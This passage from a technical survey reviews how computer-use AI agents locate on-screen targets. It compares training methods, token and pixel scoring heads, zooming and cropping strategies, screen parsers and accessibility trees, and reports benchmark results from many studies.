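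In Shi and colleagues' experiments, supervised training on about 4.5 million examples raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score on UI-Vision from 26.9% to 39.9%, but added less than one point on ScreenSpot-Pro and lowered the score on ScreenSpot-V2 from 93.5% to 91.2%. Reinforcement learning with a plain hit reward, on about 63,000 selected examples, then added 5.0 points on UI-Vision, 3.0 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 1.7 on ScreenSpot-V2.

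Supervised training probably taught the model about unfamiliar software, and reinforcement learning probably made it apply what it had learned more reliably. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces. A model that hasn't learned what an icon means may never click it, whereas a supervised example directly provides the correct place to click.

### Wrong boxes and ignored consequences

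The reward depends on accurate bounding boxes. Suppose the box for Align Right is mistakenly placed over Justify, and the model, told to click Align Right, does so seven times and clicks Justify once. The seven correct clicks each get an advantage of −0.38, and the mistaken one gets +2.65. If the wrong box is somewhere the model never clicks, all the rewards are zero and the example does no harm, whereas supervised training would still teach the wrong position. Reinforcement learning is therefore less vulnerable than supervised training to absurd labels, but it can strongly reinforce plausible mistakes.

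Yang and colleagues filter out misplaced boxes with OmniParser, much as Zhao and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues found automatic filters unreliable and had people correct the labels, which left 111,000 examples. The Ant Group team generates web pages and tests nine points on each target to check that it is visible and uncovered.

Training only on instructions that have a target may also teach a model never to refuse. OpenCUA-32B correctly refused 4 of the 54 impossible requests in OSWorld-G (7.4%) when the instructions were clearer, but none after GTA1's training. Four cases are too few to prove that the training caused the change, but the reward gave the model no reason to refuse. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that VISTA would need to handle refusals separately, and UI-Venus-2's training data includes impossible instructions.

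A hit reward also does not reflect the effect of a miss. A click on an empty margin and a click on "Delete" both score 0, although the first changes nothing and the second may destroy the user's work. The reward also gives no credit for clicking another control that would do the same job, such as a menu command for right alignment. Training on whole tasks can account for both cases because it rewards the document's final state.

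## Pointing at image regions instead of writing coordinates

A model can also give a position without writing digits. Each visual token corresponds to a known square of the screenshot, so a small added network can score every token against the instruction, and the program clicks in the square with the highest score. This avoids the mismatch between digits and distances described earlier and saves the time spent writing numbers.

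### Scoring every visual token

Several later designs build on *GUI-Actor* (2025), from researchers at Microsoft and two universities. The model writes its command as usual but puts a special token where the coordinates would go. The vector for that token depends on both the screenshot and the instruction. An added network, the action head, converts it into a vector z and converts each visual token into a vector zᵢ of the same length, d. It then scores each visual token and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

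$$\alpha_i=\frac{z\cdot z_i}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{\alpha_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j}}$$

Training treats every visual token that overlaps the target's box as correct and pushes the shares towards an even split among them.

Suppose each visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels and the Align Right button again runs from 600 to 624 across and 84 to 108 down. The button overlaps two tokens, which cover 588 to 616 and 616 to 644 across. Both count as correct, but the centre of the second, (630, 98), is on the Justify button. One version of GUI-Actor therefore groups neighbouring high-scoring tokens and also considers each group's weighted centre. If these two tokens have equal weights, their weighted centre is (616, 98), which is inside Align Right.

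GUI-Actor can highlight several candidates in one pass. When told to check the shopping cart, it highlighted both a text link and an icon in the corner, although the benchmark accepts only the icon. A second model, the verifier, can then check whether each of up to 20 marked candidates fits the instruction. This step raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 40.7% to 44.2%, but it requires extra model calls.

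The researchers also tried training only the action head, leaving the rest of Qwen2-VL-7B unchanged. The model's ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 1.6% to 22.9%, or to 35.8% with the verifier. The base model probably already encoded much of the information about where things were on the screen but lacked a way to output it, although the head has about 100 million weights and could have learned some of this information itself.

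### Sharper attention in V2P and GUI-AIMA

In *V2P*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that GUI-Actor's attention leaked into the background and that its training labels weighted the edge of a button as heavily as its middle. They added a penalty for attention outside the target and replaced the uniform labels with a bell curve centred on the target. With the same training data and a 7-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 44.6% to 52.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but by only 0.3 points on ScreenSpot-V2.

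Chen and colleagues emphasise small targets, but on ScreenSpot-Pro the gain was 6.3 points for both the smallest and the largest size groups. The bell curve is also surprisingly wide. By the paper's formula, its standard deviation equals the target's full width horizontally and its full height vertically, so only about 15% of the curve falls inside the box. Chen and colleagues write that larger values of the width setting broaden the curve, but in their formula larger values narrow it, so it's unclear which width worked best.

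*GUI-AIMA* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses the attention the language model already computes instead of an action head. It adds a token after the instruction and trains that token's attention to fall on the target. A language model has many attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation, and not all of them connect words with image regions. The method therefore finds the instruction token whose vectors most resemble those of the image, and gives more weight to the heads through which that token attends strongly to the screenshot.

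In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and 45,000 training examples, GUI-Actor's design scored 36.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Weighting the attention heads equally scored 40.2%, weighting them selectively scored 42.1%, and adding centre-weighted labels to selective weighting scored 43.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the existing attention, and less came from how the heads were weighted.

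### One score per pixel

These methods give each visual token a single score, even when it covers parts of two buttons. *Seg2Click* (Wang and Huang, 2026) instead predicts a score for every pixel, so a token that covers 32 by 32 pixels gets 1,024 scores. It keeps the pixels that score above 0.5, finds the largest connected area and clicks its centre. The training labels are 1 for pixels inside the target's box and 0 for all others.

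Wang and Huang compared three kinds of output on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Seg2Click, which scores pixels, reached 44.3%, written coordinates 42.8%, and GUI-Actor's method, which scores whole tokens, 39.4%. Seg2Click beat written coordinates by only 24 clicks out of 1,581.

GUI-Actor's own comparison showed a much larger advantage, with 40.7% for token scoring and 15.6% for written coordinates. In *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B both ways on 100,000 examples. Token scoring averaged 65.3% over five benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for written coordinates. The three studies used successive generations of Qwen models, and the advantage shrank with each generation. The newer models had probably been trained much more on writing coordinates before these experiments, although the models also differ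 in size.

Tests by Tian and colleagues support this explanation. Seg2Click-4B scored 50.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, while Qwen3.5-4B, the model it started from, scored 55.0% by writing coordinates with no further training. Seg2Click-4B did better on ScreenSpot-V2, scoring 93.3% to Qwen3.5-4B's 90.6%. Its training screenshots came mostly from web pages, which may explain why it did worse on the professional software in ScreenSpot-Pro.

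Wu and colleagues also let the model look again without making a new crop. After scoring the visual tokens, their model averages the tokens' vectors, weighted by score, and uses the result as its next input. It does this four times, and training teaches it to narrow the search from the whole screen to a group of elements and then to the target. This raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score from 53.2% to 56.3% with 3.5% more computation.

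### Reading coordinates from fixed bins

GUI-Decisions and GUI-Swift, both from 2026, predict coordinates without writing them one token at a time. As Tian and colleagues describe them, the input ends with a fixed set of answer positions, which the model fills in a single pass with probabilities for bins that each cover a range of coordinates. The program then uses the probabilities of neighbouring bins to refine the predicted coordinates.

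Suppose there are 100 bins across the screen. If one bin gets 70% of the probability and its right-hand neighbour gets 30%, the program clicks 30% of the way from the first bin's centre to the second's. On a screen 1280 pixels wide, each bin covers about 13 pixels, so shifting 10% of the probability between the two bins moves the click by about 1 pixel. On a screen 5120 pixels wide, each bin covers about 51 pixels, and the same shift moves the click by about 5. A 24-pixel icon on the wider screen fits inside half a bin, so the model has to split the probability between bins precisely to click on it.

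The limits on visual tokens mentioned earlier may reduce accuracy more than the bins do. GUI-Decisions-31B receives 280 visual tokens, so on a 2560 by 1440 screen each would cover about five times the area of the average ScreenSpot-Pro target. The model scored 12.0% on that benchmark, slightly less than the 2-billion-parameter version.

### PixelOne's search teacher

PixelOne (Tian et al., November 2026) tries to combine the accuracy of a step-by-step search with the speed of a single pass. A teacher model learns to search for targets, and a student model learns from it to find them directly.

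The teacher starts from VideoJEV, a model that answers questions about videos by scoring a list of options. Here the options are the rows and columns of a grid:

1. The teacher sees the whole screenshot, divided into four rows and four columns. It gives each row and each column a probability, and a cell's score is the product of the two. The program keeps the two best cells.
2. The program enlarges a crop around each of the two cells and divides it into eight rows and eight columns. The teacher scores these and also estimates whether the target is visible in the crop. Each new cell's score is the product of its row, column and visibility probabilities and the score of the cell it came from. The program again keeps the best two.
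3. The teacher repeats the second step, and the program clicks the centre of the best cell.

On a 4K screen, the cells shrink from 960 by 540 pixels to roughly 149 by 84 and then 23 by 13, counting the margin around each crop.

Keeping two cells lets the teacher recover when the wrong cell ranks first in the first round. Suppose the wrong cell scores 0.5 and the right one 0.3. If the teacher then estimates the probability that the target is visible as 0.1 in the wrong cell's crop and 0.9 in the right cell's, the products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the right cell now ranks first. To improve at such corrections, the teacher is trained partly on crops it chose in earlier searches.

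The 4-billion-parameter teacher chose the right cell in the first round for 68% of ScreenSpot-Pro targets. Clicking the centre of such a large cell hit only 1.2% of them, but accuracy rose to 17.4% after the second round and 55.2% after the third. The search averaged 2.4 seconds per target across four benchmarks, because it needs three passes through the language model and five through the vision encoder.

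### A student that finds the target in one pass

The student starts as a copy of the teacher. It uses the same scoring network, but now scores the visual tokens of the full-resolution screenshot. A second, much smaller network then scores the 1,024 pixels covered by the highest-scoring token, and the program clicks the highest-scoring pixel.

The student learns from the correct box and from the teacher's scores for the cells the teacher reached at the end of its search. These scores give the student more information than a single click would, because they also show which other places the teacher gave high scores. Parts of the screen that the teacher never searched in detail have no score, so the student doesn't learn to treat them as wrong. If the teacher's final click missed the target, the student learns only from the box.

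With about 21,600 training targets, starting from the teacher's weights raised the 4-billion-parameter student's average accuracy on four benchmarks by 8.0 points, and learning from the teacher's scores added another 4.2. The larger student, which has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, gained only 2.7 and 0.8 points, respectively. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the larger student reached 56.3% by learning from the teacher's scores and 53.6% by copying its final click.

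Tian and colleagues then trained all the weights on 500,000 targets to produce the PixelOne-Pro models. This raised the smaller model's average from 68.1% to 80.6%. They didn't train a Pro model without the teacher, so it isn't clear how much the teacher contributes to the finished models. Its contribution was already small in the larger student and might shrink further with more data.

### Making sure the top pixel is a valid click

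A model can assign most of the probability to the target and still miss it. In an example from the paper, ten pixels inside the target's bounding box have a probability of 0.09 each, for a total of 0.90, and one pixel outside has 0.10. The program clicks the single most probable pixel, which is the one outside the box.

A standard loss based on the total probability inside the box hardly penalises this mistake, since −log 0.9 is only 0.11. PixelOne's loss instead compares a pixel k inside the box with all the pixels outside the box in the same visual token:

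$$\ell_k=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{v\ \text{outside}}e^{z_v-z_k}\Bigr)$$

Here z is a pixel's score before the program converts scores to probabilities, so each term in the sum is the outside pixel's probability divided by k's. In the example, every inside pixel has a loss of log(1 + 0.10/0.09), or about 0.75. If any inside pixel's loss falls below log 2, or about 0.69, the sum is less than 1, so every outside pixel scores lower than that inside pixel and the click is valid.

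Training applies the loss to the highest-scoring 20% of the target's pixels in each visual token. On average, this worked better than using only the highest-scoring pixel or all of them.

The new loss raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 4.1 points in a test where two versions of the larger student always chose the same visual tokens. When the chosen token contained part of the target, the average probability inside the box was 76.8% with the new loss and 77.4% with the old. The improvement therefore came from the ranking of the pixels, as intended.

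### Accuracy and seconds per target

Tian and colleagues themselves ran all the models below and timed them on an H200 chip, one target at a time. The averages cover ScreenSpot, ScreenSpot-V2, ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G.

| Model | Output | ScreenSpot-Pro, % | Average, % | Seconds per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Decisions-2B | Bins | 14.0 | 49.6 | 0.08 |
| GUI-Decisions-31B | Bins | 12.0 | 55.3 | 0.14 |
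| GUI-Swift-4B | Bins | 29.2 | 62.6 | 0.12 |
| Seg2Click-9B | Pixel mask | 55.3 | 75.4 | 0.35 |
| GUI-AIMA-3B | Token scores | 53.9 | 75.1 | 2.12 |
| V2P-7B | Token scores | 52.3 | 73.4 | 2.49 |
| PixelOne-Pro-4B | Token, then pixel | 68.1 | 80.6 | 0.32 |
| PixelOne-Pro-35B | Token, then pixel | 72.0 | 83.8 | 0.43 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | Written coordinates | 66.1 | 79.2 | 1.00 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Written coordinates | 69.6 | 81.3 | 1.09 |
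| UI-Venus-2-9B | Written coordinates | 72.0 | 85.0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untuned | Written coordinates | 55.0 | 72.5 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, untuned | Written coordinates | 60.0 | 80.4 | 2.32 |

PixelOne-Pro is by far the most accurate of the models that don't write coordinates, but UI-Venus-2-9B, which writes them, has the highest average overall. The comparison seems fair to UI-Venus-2-9B, since its score of 72.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro is close to the 73.0% that Ant Group reports.

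Much of the delay in the other coordinate-writing models comes from long answers. UI-Venus-2 needs about 11 passes through the language model per target, counting the first, while GUI-Owl-1.5 needs about 35 and the untuned Qwen3.5-4B more than 40. A short text format therefore achieves most of the possible speedup. PixelOne-Pro-35B is 0.15 seconds faster per target than UI-Venus-2-9B, or about 7.5 seconds over fifty clicks. On ScreenSpot-Pro the difference is only 0.05 seconds, because reading the large screenshots takes most of the time. PixelOne-Pro-35B also needs far more memory to hold its weights.

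A single pass doesn't guarantee speed either. V2P and GUI-AIMA took more than 2 seconds per target. Zhou and colleagues timed GUI-AIMA at 0.78 seconds on OSWorld-G, compared with 1.14 for written coordinates, but GUI-AIMA took 4.5 seconds with a slower method of computing attention. Software differences and the larger screens in the other benchmarks may explain why the two measurements disagree.

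### Region errors and pixel errors

PixelOne makes its choice in two stages, so researchers can count the errors at each stage. Tian and colleagues counted them for earlier student models, which were trained on the 21,600 targets with a loss that used only the best pixel. The table shows results for the larger student model on ScreenSpot-Pro's 1,581 targets.

| Outcome | Box only | Box and teacher's scores |
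|---|---|---|
| Wrong visual token | 511 | 506 |
| Right token, wrong pixel | 251 | 185 |
| Hit | 819 | 890 |

The teacher's scores mainly improved the final choice of pixel. With them, the student still chose the wrong visual token in 73% of its remaining misses. Some of those tokens were next to the target, so the student hadn't necessarily chosen the wrong element each time. Still, it hit 73.1% of text targets and only 29.1% of icons, which suggests that it often didn't recognise the icon. There is no published breakdown for the Pro models, whose longer training may have changed the proportions.

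### Drags, missing targets and plain text

A text answer can contain a complete action. For example, the format of Kumbhar and colleagues shown earlier can also include text to type. GUI-Actor keeps part of this flexibility because it writes the rest of the command as text. PixelOne returns only a click position, so another model has to decide whether to click, type or scroll.

Dragging needs a start and an end position. An agent could run PixelOne once for each, but the end is often an empty spot or a point on a slider, and these models are trained on boxes around elements. Results on fine-grained actions, such as putting the cursor between two words, also suggest a weakness. Zhou and colleagues list OSWorld-G scores on these actions of 38.2% for GUI-Actor-7B and 46.9% for Jedi-7B, which has the same base model but writes coordinates. GUI-Actor-7B scored higher on recognising elements, 62.7%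 to 55.5%. The two models had different training data, so the output method may not be the only cause of these differences.

Missing targets are also a problem. The shares always add up to 1, so some visual token always gets the largest share, even if the requested button isn't on the screen. The agent would need a minimum score or a separate "not found" option. PixelOne's teacher estimates whether a target is visible, but its student only returns a click. The OSWorld-G results above leave out the impossible requests. Seg2Click could in principle return an empty mask. Wang and Huang list confidence-aware click selection as future work. Models that write text can refuse, although most of those tested earlier never did.

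General models still mostly write coordinates because the method is simple and works with existing language models, as *GUI-Actor* acknowledges. The same text output can express a click, a paragraph or code, and reinforcement learning can reward it without changing the model's design. An added scoring network needs the model's internal vectors, which outside developers can't get from closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra. The speed advantage of pointing matters less in a native agent, which may write a long plan before a dozen tokens of coordinates, than in a modular system, where the grounding model only finds the place to click.

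## Zooming, numbered marks and interface trees at run time

Developers can make even a closed model more accurate by changing its input. The program that runs the agent can enlarge part of the screenshot, number the controls, or supply the operating system's list of interface elements. These aids take extra time or tokens and help most when a model is poor at locating elements on its own.

### Predict, crop, enlarge, predict again

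In the basic form of zooming, the model predicts a click from the whole screenshot. The program cuts out a rectangle around that point, enlarges it and asks the model again. It then converts the second answer back to screen coordinates. If the crop runs from x₀ to x₁ across and the model sees it at a width of W pixels, an answer u corresponds to

$$x=x_0+\frac{x_1-x_0}{W}\,u$$

and the vertical coordinate works the same way.

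Suppose the target is the 24-pixel icon at (3000, 1200) on a 4K screen, and the first click lands at (2950, 1230). A 960-by-540-pixel crop centered on that click contains the icon. Enlarging the crop by a factor of four makes the icon 96 pixels wide, enough to span three visual tokens. If the second click is off by 20 pixels in the enlarged crop, it is off by only 5 on the screen and still hits the icon.

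A crop from the original screenshot restores any detail lost when the screenshot was shrunk. Even if no detail was lost, enlarging the crop spreads the target icon over more tokens, and cropping removes other controls that the model might select instead.

If the first click were at (2400, 1230), the crop would end at 2880 and miss the icon. Every later crop lies inside that one, so further zooming can't recover the icon. The program has to return to the full screen or follow several crops at once, as PixelOne's teacher does with its two best cells. Lin and colleagues, who proposed Re-Prefill, argue that stacking separate runs can't correct earlier errors because no visual information passes between them. This holds for a single chain of crops, but a program that compares several independent answers can discard a bad one.

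### Four zooming methods

*Visual Test-time Scaling for GUI Agent Grounding* (Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2025) introduces RegionFocus, which zooms in only after a suspected error. On a live web page, a click that changes nothing can trigger the zoom. On a fixed screenshot, the program marks the predicted point with a pink star and asks the model whether that point is correct. If the answer is no, the model picks a new point of interest and proposes an action for each of several crops around it. The program then marks the proposals on the screenshot, and the model chooses one.

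Stars also mark places the agent has already tried. On a subset of web tasks, the agent succeeded 43.2% of the time with stars and 37.2% of the time when the same history was written as coordinates.

*Zoom in, Click out* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced ZoomClick, which zooms in on every target after choosing where to start. The model predicts a click on the full screenshot and on each quarter of it. If a quarter's prediction nearly matches the full-screenshot prediction, the program starts from the quarter's prediction. Otherwise it starts from the full-screenshot prediction. It then halves the width and height of the view around each new prediction until it reaches a minimum size or a set number of rounds. The starting check raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro after one crop from 67.2% to 71.3%, but required four more predictions.

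The best minimum crop size depends on the model. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 65.2% with no minimum and 72.3% when each side of the crop had to be at least 1,024 pixels. UI-Venus-7B, a specialised model, did best with a minimum of 384 pixels and scored almost three points lower at 896.

UI-Zoomer, from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UI-Zoomer*, uses disagreement to decide whether to zoom. The model draws eight boxes, sampling its tokens at random. If the boxes overlap well and the model gave its tokens high probabilities, the program accepts the box that agrees with the most others. If not, it drops the two boxes furthest from the middle and uses the other six to set the size of the crop:

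$$\sigma^2=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(z_i-\mu)^2+\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\frac{s_i}{4}\right)^2$$

Here zᵢ is the centre of box i along one axis, μ is the mean of the centres, sᵢ is the box's width or height along that axis, and K is 6. In one setting, the crop's side is five times σ, with a minimum of 512 pixels. If the centres have a standard deviation of 300 pixels horizontally and the boxes are 40 pixels wide, the crop is about 1,500 pixels wide.

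This calculation adds little accuracy. With UI-Venus-7B, a crop of fixed proportions scored 61.35% on ScreenSpot-Pro and the calculated crop scored 61.80%, a difference of about seven questions. Deciding when to zoom matters more on easy screens. On ScreenSpot-V2, zooming on nearly every target almost doubled the running time and made the models less accurate than not zooming. DiMo-GUI, an earlier method that crops repeatedly, took eleven times as long on that benchmark and lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 77.2%.

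*MVP* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) combines click predictions from several crops of a screenshot. When the researchers first added a 28-pixel border to each ScreenSpot-Pro screenshot, GTA1-7B's predictions moved by 193 pixels on average. About 7% of its answers went from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. MVP uses the model's attention to choose promising crops, predicts a click on each crop and on the full screenshot, groups nearby predictions, and clicks the centre of the largest group. This assumes that correct predictions land close together while errors scatter. MVP doesn't work with closed models because it needs the model's internal attention values.

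The table pairs methods that different researchers tested on the same model.

| Model | Method | ScreenSpot-Pro before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RegionFocus | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-Zoomer | 27.6 | 41.0 |
| UI-Venus-7B | UI-Zoomer | 50.0 | 61.8 |
| UI-Venus-7B | ZoomClick | 50.3 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | ZoomClick | 54.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MVP | 55.3 | 74.0 |

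ZoomClick and MVP gained almost the same amount on Qwen3-VL-32B. RegionFocus gained least on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but did better with the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, raising its score from 47.8% to 61.6%. UI-Zoomer's figures may be slightly too high because Tang and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each model and benchmark.

Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't work nearly as well as looking at different crops. In *ScaleDiag*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers to each question from an unchanged screenshot. At least one of the eight was right 5 to 11 percentage points more often than the model's single best answer. But choosing the most central of the eight changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points, because the right answer often appeared only once or twice. MVP's grouping probably works better because most of its answers come from enlarged views.

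Zooming also helped on live websites. On WebVoyager, a set of 643 web tasks, RegionFocus raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success rate from 42.4% to 52.7%. It ran 5.8 times per task on average. With UI-TARS-72B, the agent took about 20% more browser steps, not counting the extra model calls for zooming.

### Numbered marks and screen parsers

Set-of-Mark, a method from 2023, turns localisation into multiple choice. A detector finds the elements in an image, the program draws a number on each, and the model answers with a number, which the program converts to a position. However, the model can't choose a control the detector missed. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a dense toolbar where Set-of-Mark left out the requested button.

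Screen parsers such as OmniParser, which can label training data, can also supply the list of elements at run time. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, OmniParser V2 raised GPT-4o's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 0.8% to 39.5%, with 56.8% on text but only 11.6% on icons. Given a list of boxes, the model doesn't have to write coordinates, but it still has to recognise the right icon.

GUI-Lens uses detected elements as hints instead of a fixed list of choices:

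1. A text reader and an element detector list what they find in the screenshot, with the position of each item.
2. The model receives the image, the instruction and up to 60 of these items, and chooses a region to enlarge. It can repeat this step, usually up to eight times.
3. The program marks each proposed crop or click on the image, and a separate call to the same model accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the search restarts from the full screen.
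4. The model gives the final position, either as an item from the list or as a point of its own.

The model chooses the crops itself, so they don't depend on an early guess at exactly where to click. With GPT-5.5, this worked better than centring each crop on the last predicted click. Luo and colleagues had found the opposite with a version of UI-TARS-7B, which succeeded on 28.1% of web tasks when it chose its own regions and on 43.2% with fixed crops around a point. Newer general models may be better at choosing regions.

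### Where the factor of 9.3 comes from

Fu and colleagues report that GUI-Lens improves accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by up to 9.3 times. The table shows the starting scores and the largest image each model received, in millions of pixels. A 4K screenshot has 8.3 million pixels.

| Model | Largest image, million pixels | Direct click, % | With GUI-Lens, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.65 | 7.5 | 69.5 |
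| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6.21 | 18.3 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.81 | 26.6 | 72.9 |
| MiniMax-M3.1 | 4.07 | 45.9 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 2.25 | 57.4 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.24 | 74.8 | 87.9 |

The factor of 9.3 refers to Gemma's rise from 7.5% to 69.5%. GPT-5.5 reached a much higher final score but improved by a factor of only 1.2. OmniParser raised GPT-4o's accuracy by a factor of about 49, but the model still missed six targets in ten.

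Some of the starting scores are also low for reasons unrelated to the models' ability. Gemma received less than a tenth of a 4K screenshot's pixels. Claude Opus 4.7 started at 57.4%, whereas Anthropic reports 79.5% for it without tools. Fu and colleagues ran it through a service that shrinks images to 2,000 pixels on the long side, and Anthropic let the model reason at length in its own test. GUI-Lens adds about 25 points to the 57.4% starting score, but its result is about 3 points above Anthropic's figure.

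Anthropic's score for the same model with Python is higher still, at 87.6%. With either Python or Claude's zoom action, the model decides whether to look again, so easy targets need not use extra tokens. If Opus 4.7 looked at two crops before every click, each enlarged to the model's limit of 4,784 tokens, a session of fifty clicks would use about 718,000 image tokens, compared with 239,000 without the crops.

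On 300 examples with GPT-5.5, GUI-Lens gained 10.3 points with at most two crops and no checking, and took 1.27 times as long as a direct click. With checking, raising the limit from two crops to four produced only one more correct answer and took about a third longer. Removing the crops lowered GPT-5.5's score by 10.4 points. Removing the list of detected items lowered GPT-5.5's score by 1.0 point and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's by 14.0.

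Fu and colleagues tested the older zooming methods with three models on ScreenSpot-Pro, and GUI-Lens also beat them with all three. The older methods fared worse on the ordinary screens of OSWorld-G, where ZoomClick was 4 to 25 points less accurate than a direct click for the same models. UI-Zoomer raised accuracy for two of the models and lowered it for the third. A zooming method that works for one model on very large screens therefore needs retesting before an agent uses it with another model or on other screens.

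The strongest models gained nothing from GUI-Lens. On 100 examples from ScreenSpot-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol hit 96 targets directly and 95 with GUI-Lens. With GUI-Lens, the model found two small targets it had missed but lost three others, in one case by choosing an original file instead of its copy. The smaller GPT-6-Luna dropped from 82 to 80.

### Accessibility trees and page code

An accessibility tree, where available, can replace a detector. A web page's code can supply its text and structure, including parts that aren't on the screen. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on several platforms, lets agents use screenshots, trees or both, but its main test uses screenshots alone.

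The missing names mentioned earlier are common. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of interface data and found that, in the newer one, about 43% of the elements counted as needing a description had none. For input controls, the share was 73%. The 43% is probably somewhat too high, because the data doesn't show which images are decorative and need no description.

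Positions in a tree can also be out of date, and page code is often too long to be practical. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) ruled out full HTML because it used far more tokens than a tree or a screenshot and quickly reached many models' input limits.

In *A11y-Compressor* (2026), an agent completed 15.6% of tasks with an interface tree converted to plain text and 7.0% with screenshots. In the paper's example, a privacy notice appeared in front of a flight-booking page. With the screenshot, the agent recognised the notice but clicked in the wrong place. With the tree, it failed to detect that the notice was blocking the page and tried to use the controls behind it. The low success rates suggest a weak agent, so a model that clicks accurately might gain less from the tree.

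Adding a screenshot to the interface tree doesn't always help. In TRAP, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 tasks in a calendar application with the tree alone and 9 of 105 with both. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a sample this small could miss a moderate benefit.

*Tactile* (2026) found that adding accessibility data, with text recognition and visual methods as a fallback, helped on Mac tasks. The score of OpenAI's Codex agent rose from 41.1% to 50.0%, with a gain of 10.0 points in software with good accessibility support and 5.6 where support was limited. Because the agent also received text recognition and visual methods, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the accessibility tree, but the larger gain where trees were better suggests that they contributed.

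### What success with a crop or a list shows

A model that fails on a full screenshot but succeeds with a crop or a list may have understood the instruction but been unable to locate the target. Fu and colleagues tested parts of this explanation on the same 100 ScreenSpot-Pro examples. They checked whether the target was within a window around the model's direct click, half the screen's width and height. They also showed the model an enlarged area around the target with up to eight numbered candidates and asked for the right number.

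| Model | Direct hit, % | Target near the click, % | Right number chosen, % | With GUI-Lens, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | 80 | 64 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 22 | 78 | 78 | 80 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 46 | 92 | 94 | 83 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 | 98 | 99 | 95 |

DeepSeek-V4.1 fits the explanation well. It chose the right number for 78% of the targets but hit only 22% directly, and GUI-Lens closed the gap. Gemma 3 27B doesn't fit, because it chose the right number for only 16%, barely better than guessing among eight candidates. Llama 4 Maverick recognised many more targets than it could hit with GUI-Lens. Unlike DeepSeek-V4.1, it didn't reason before answering, which may have made it worse at choosing and checking crops.

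However, a short list also makes the choice easier by leaving out most of the wrong controls. A full screen can contain hundreds of controls, and a model that picks the right one of eight might still choose a similar-looking one elsewhere on the screen. The GUI-Primitives marking test has the same weakness, since it left only two candidates. GUI-Lens also gives the model text that another program has read, so its gains may come partly from better text recognition.

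Crops can also reveal the answer. Liu and colleagues centred theirs on the correct target, so a model that always clicked the middle would be right except when the target was near the edge of the screen. Even with this advantage, suitable crops corrected only 24.1% of the errors made on full screenshots, and they made 1.3% of the correct answers wrong. Cropping helped most with small targets and hurt performance once the target filled more than about 5% of the view, probably because too little context remained.

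Clearer wording also corrected many errors without any change to the image. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 the marked target and had it rewrite the instruction to describe the target's appearance and neighbours. This raised average accuracy across seven models and five benchmarks from 57.6% to 69.1%. Adding only the target's rough position to the original instruction helped much less, so many of the errors probably came from misinterpreting which element the instruction meant.

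Enlarging the whole screenshot is a fairer test, since it removes no candidates and gives no hint about the location. Fu and colleagues report one such case, a 23-pixel icon called "Chip planner". GPT-6.1-Sol missed it in all three attempts on the original screenshot and hit it in all three when the screenshot was 1.5 times as large. The model could clearly interpret the instruction, but the result doesn't show whether the larger image helped it recognise the icon or place the click.

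## Dragging, scrolling and checking what an action did

A click needs one accurate point, but a drag needs two, with the mouse button held down in between. If an agent hits each end 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both right 81% of the time. The ends can also be harder to locate than a button. A text selection starts and ends in the gaps between characters, and a slider's handle has to stop exactly at the intended value.

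The pointer's path can matter too. Some submenus open only while the pointer rests on a menu item, and close if it crosses another item on the way to the submenu. The submenu isn't in the earlier screenshot, so the agent has to move the pointer to the menu item and take a new screenshot before clicking. Scrolling needs less precision, because the pointer only has to be over the right part of the window. But programs scroll by different amounts for each turn of the wheel, so the agent has to take another screenshot to see which part of the content is now visible.

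### Setting a slider to 70%

Suppose a volume slider runs from 0 to 100. Its track extends from 400 to 900 pixels across the screen, and its handle is 20 pixels wide. The handle stays within the track, so its centre can only travel from 410 to 890. For a value v, the centre has to be at

$$x=410+480\,\frac{v}{100}$$

For 70%, that gives 746. Each percentage point takes up 4.8 pixels, so a model that measures 70% along the whole track would choose 750 and set the slider to 71%.

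Where the agent grabs the handle also affects the result, because many sliders keep the handle at a fixed distance from the pointer during a drag. If the agent grabs the handle 6 pixels to the right of its centre and lets go at 746, the centre ends up at 740 and the value is 69. It is more reliable to drag roughly, read the value and correct it with the arrow keys, if the slider supports them.

### Drags from a single screenshot

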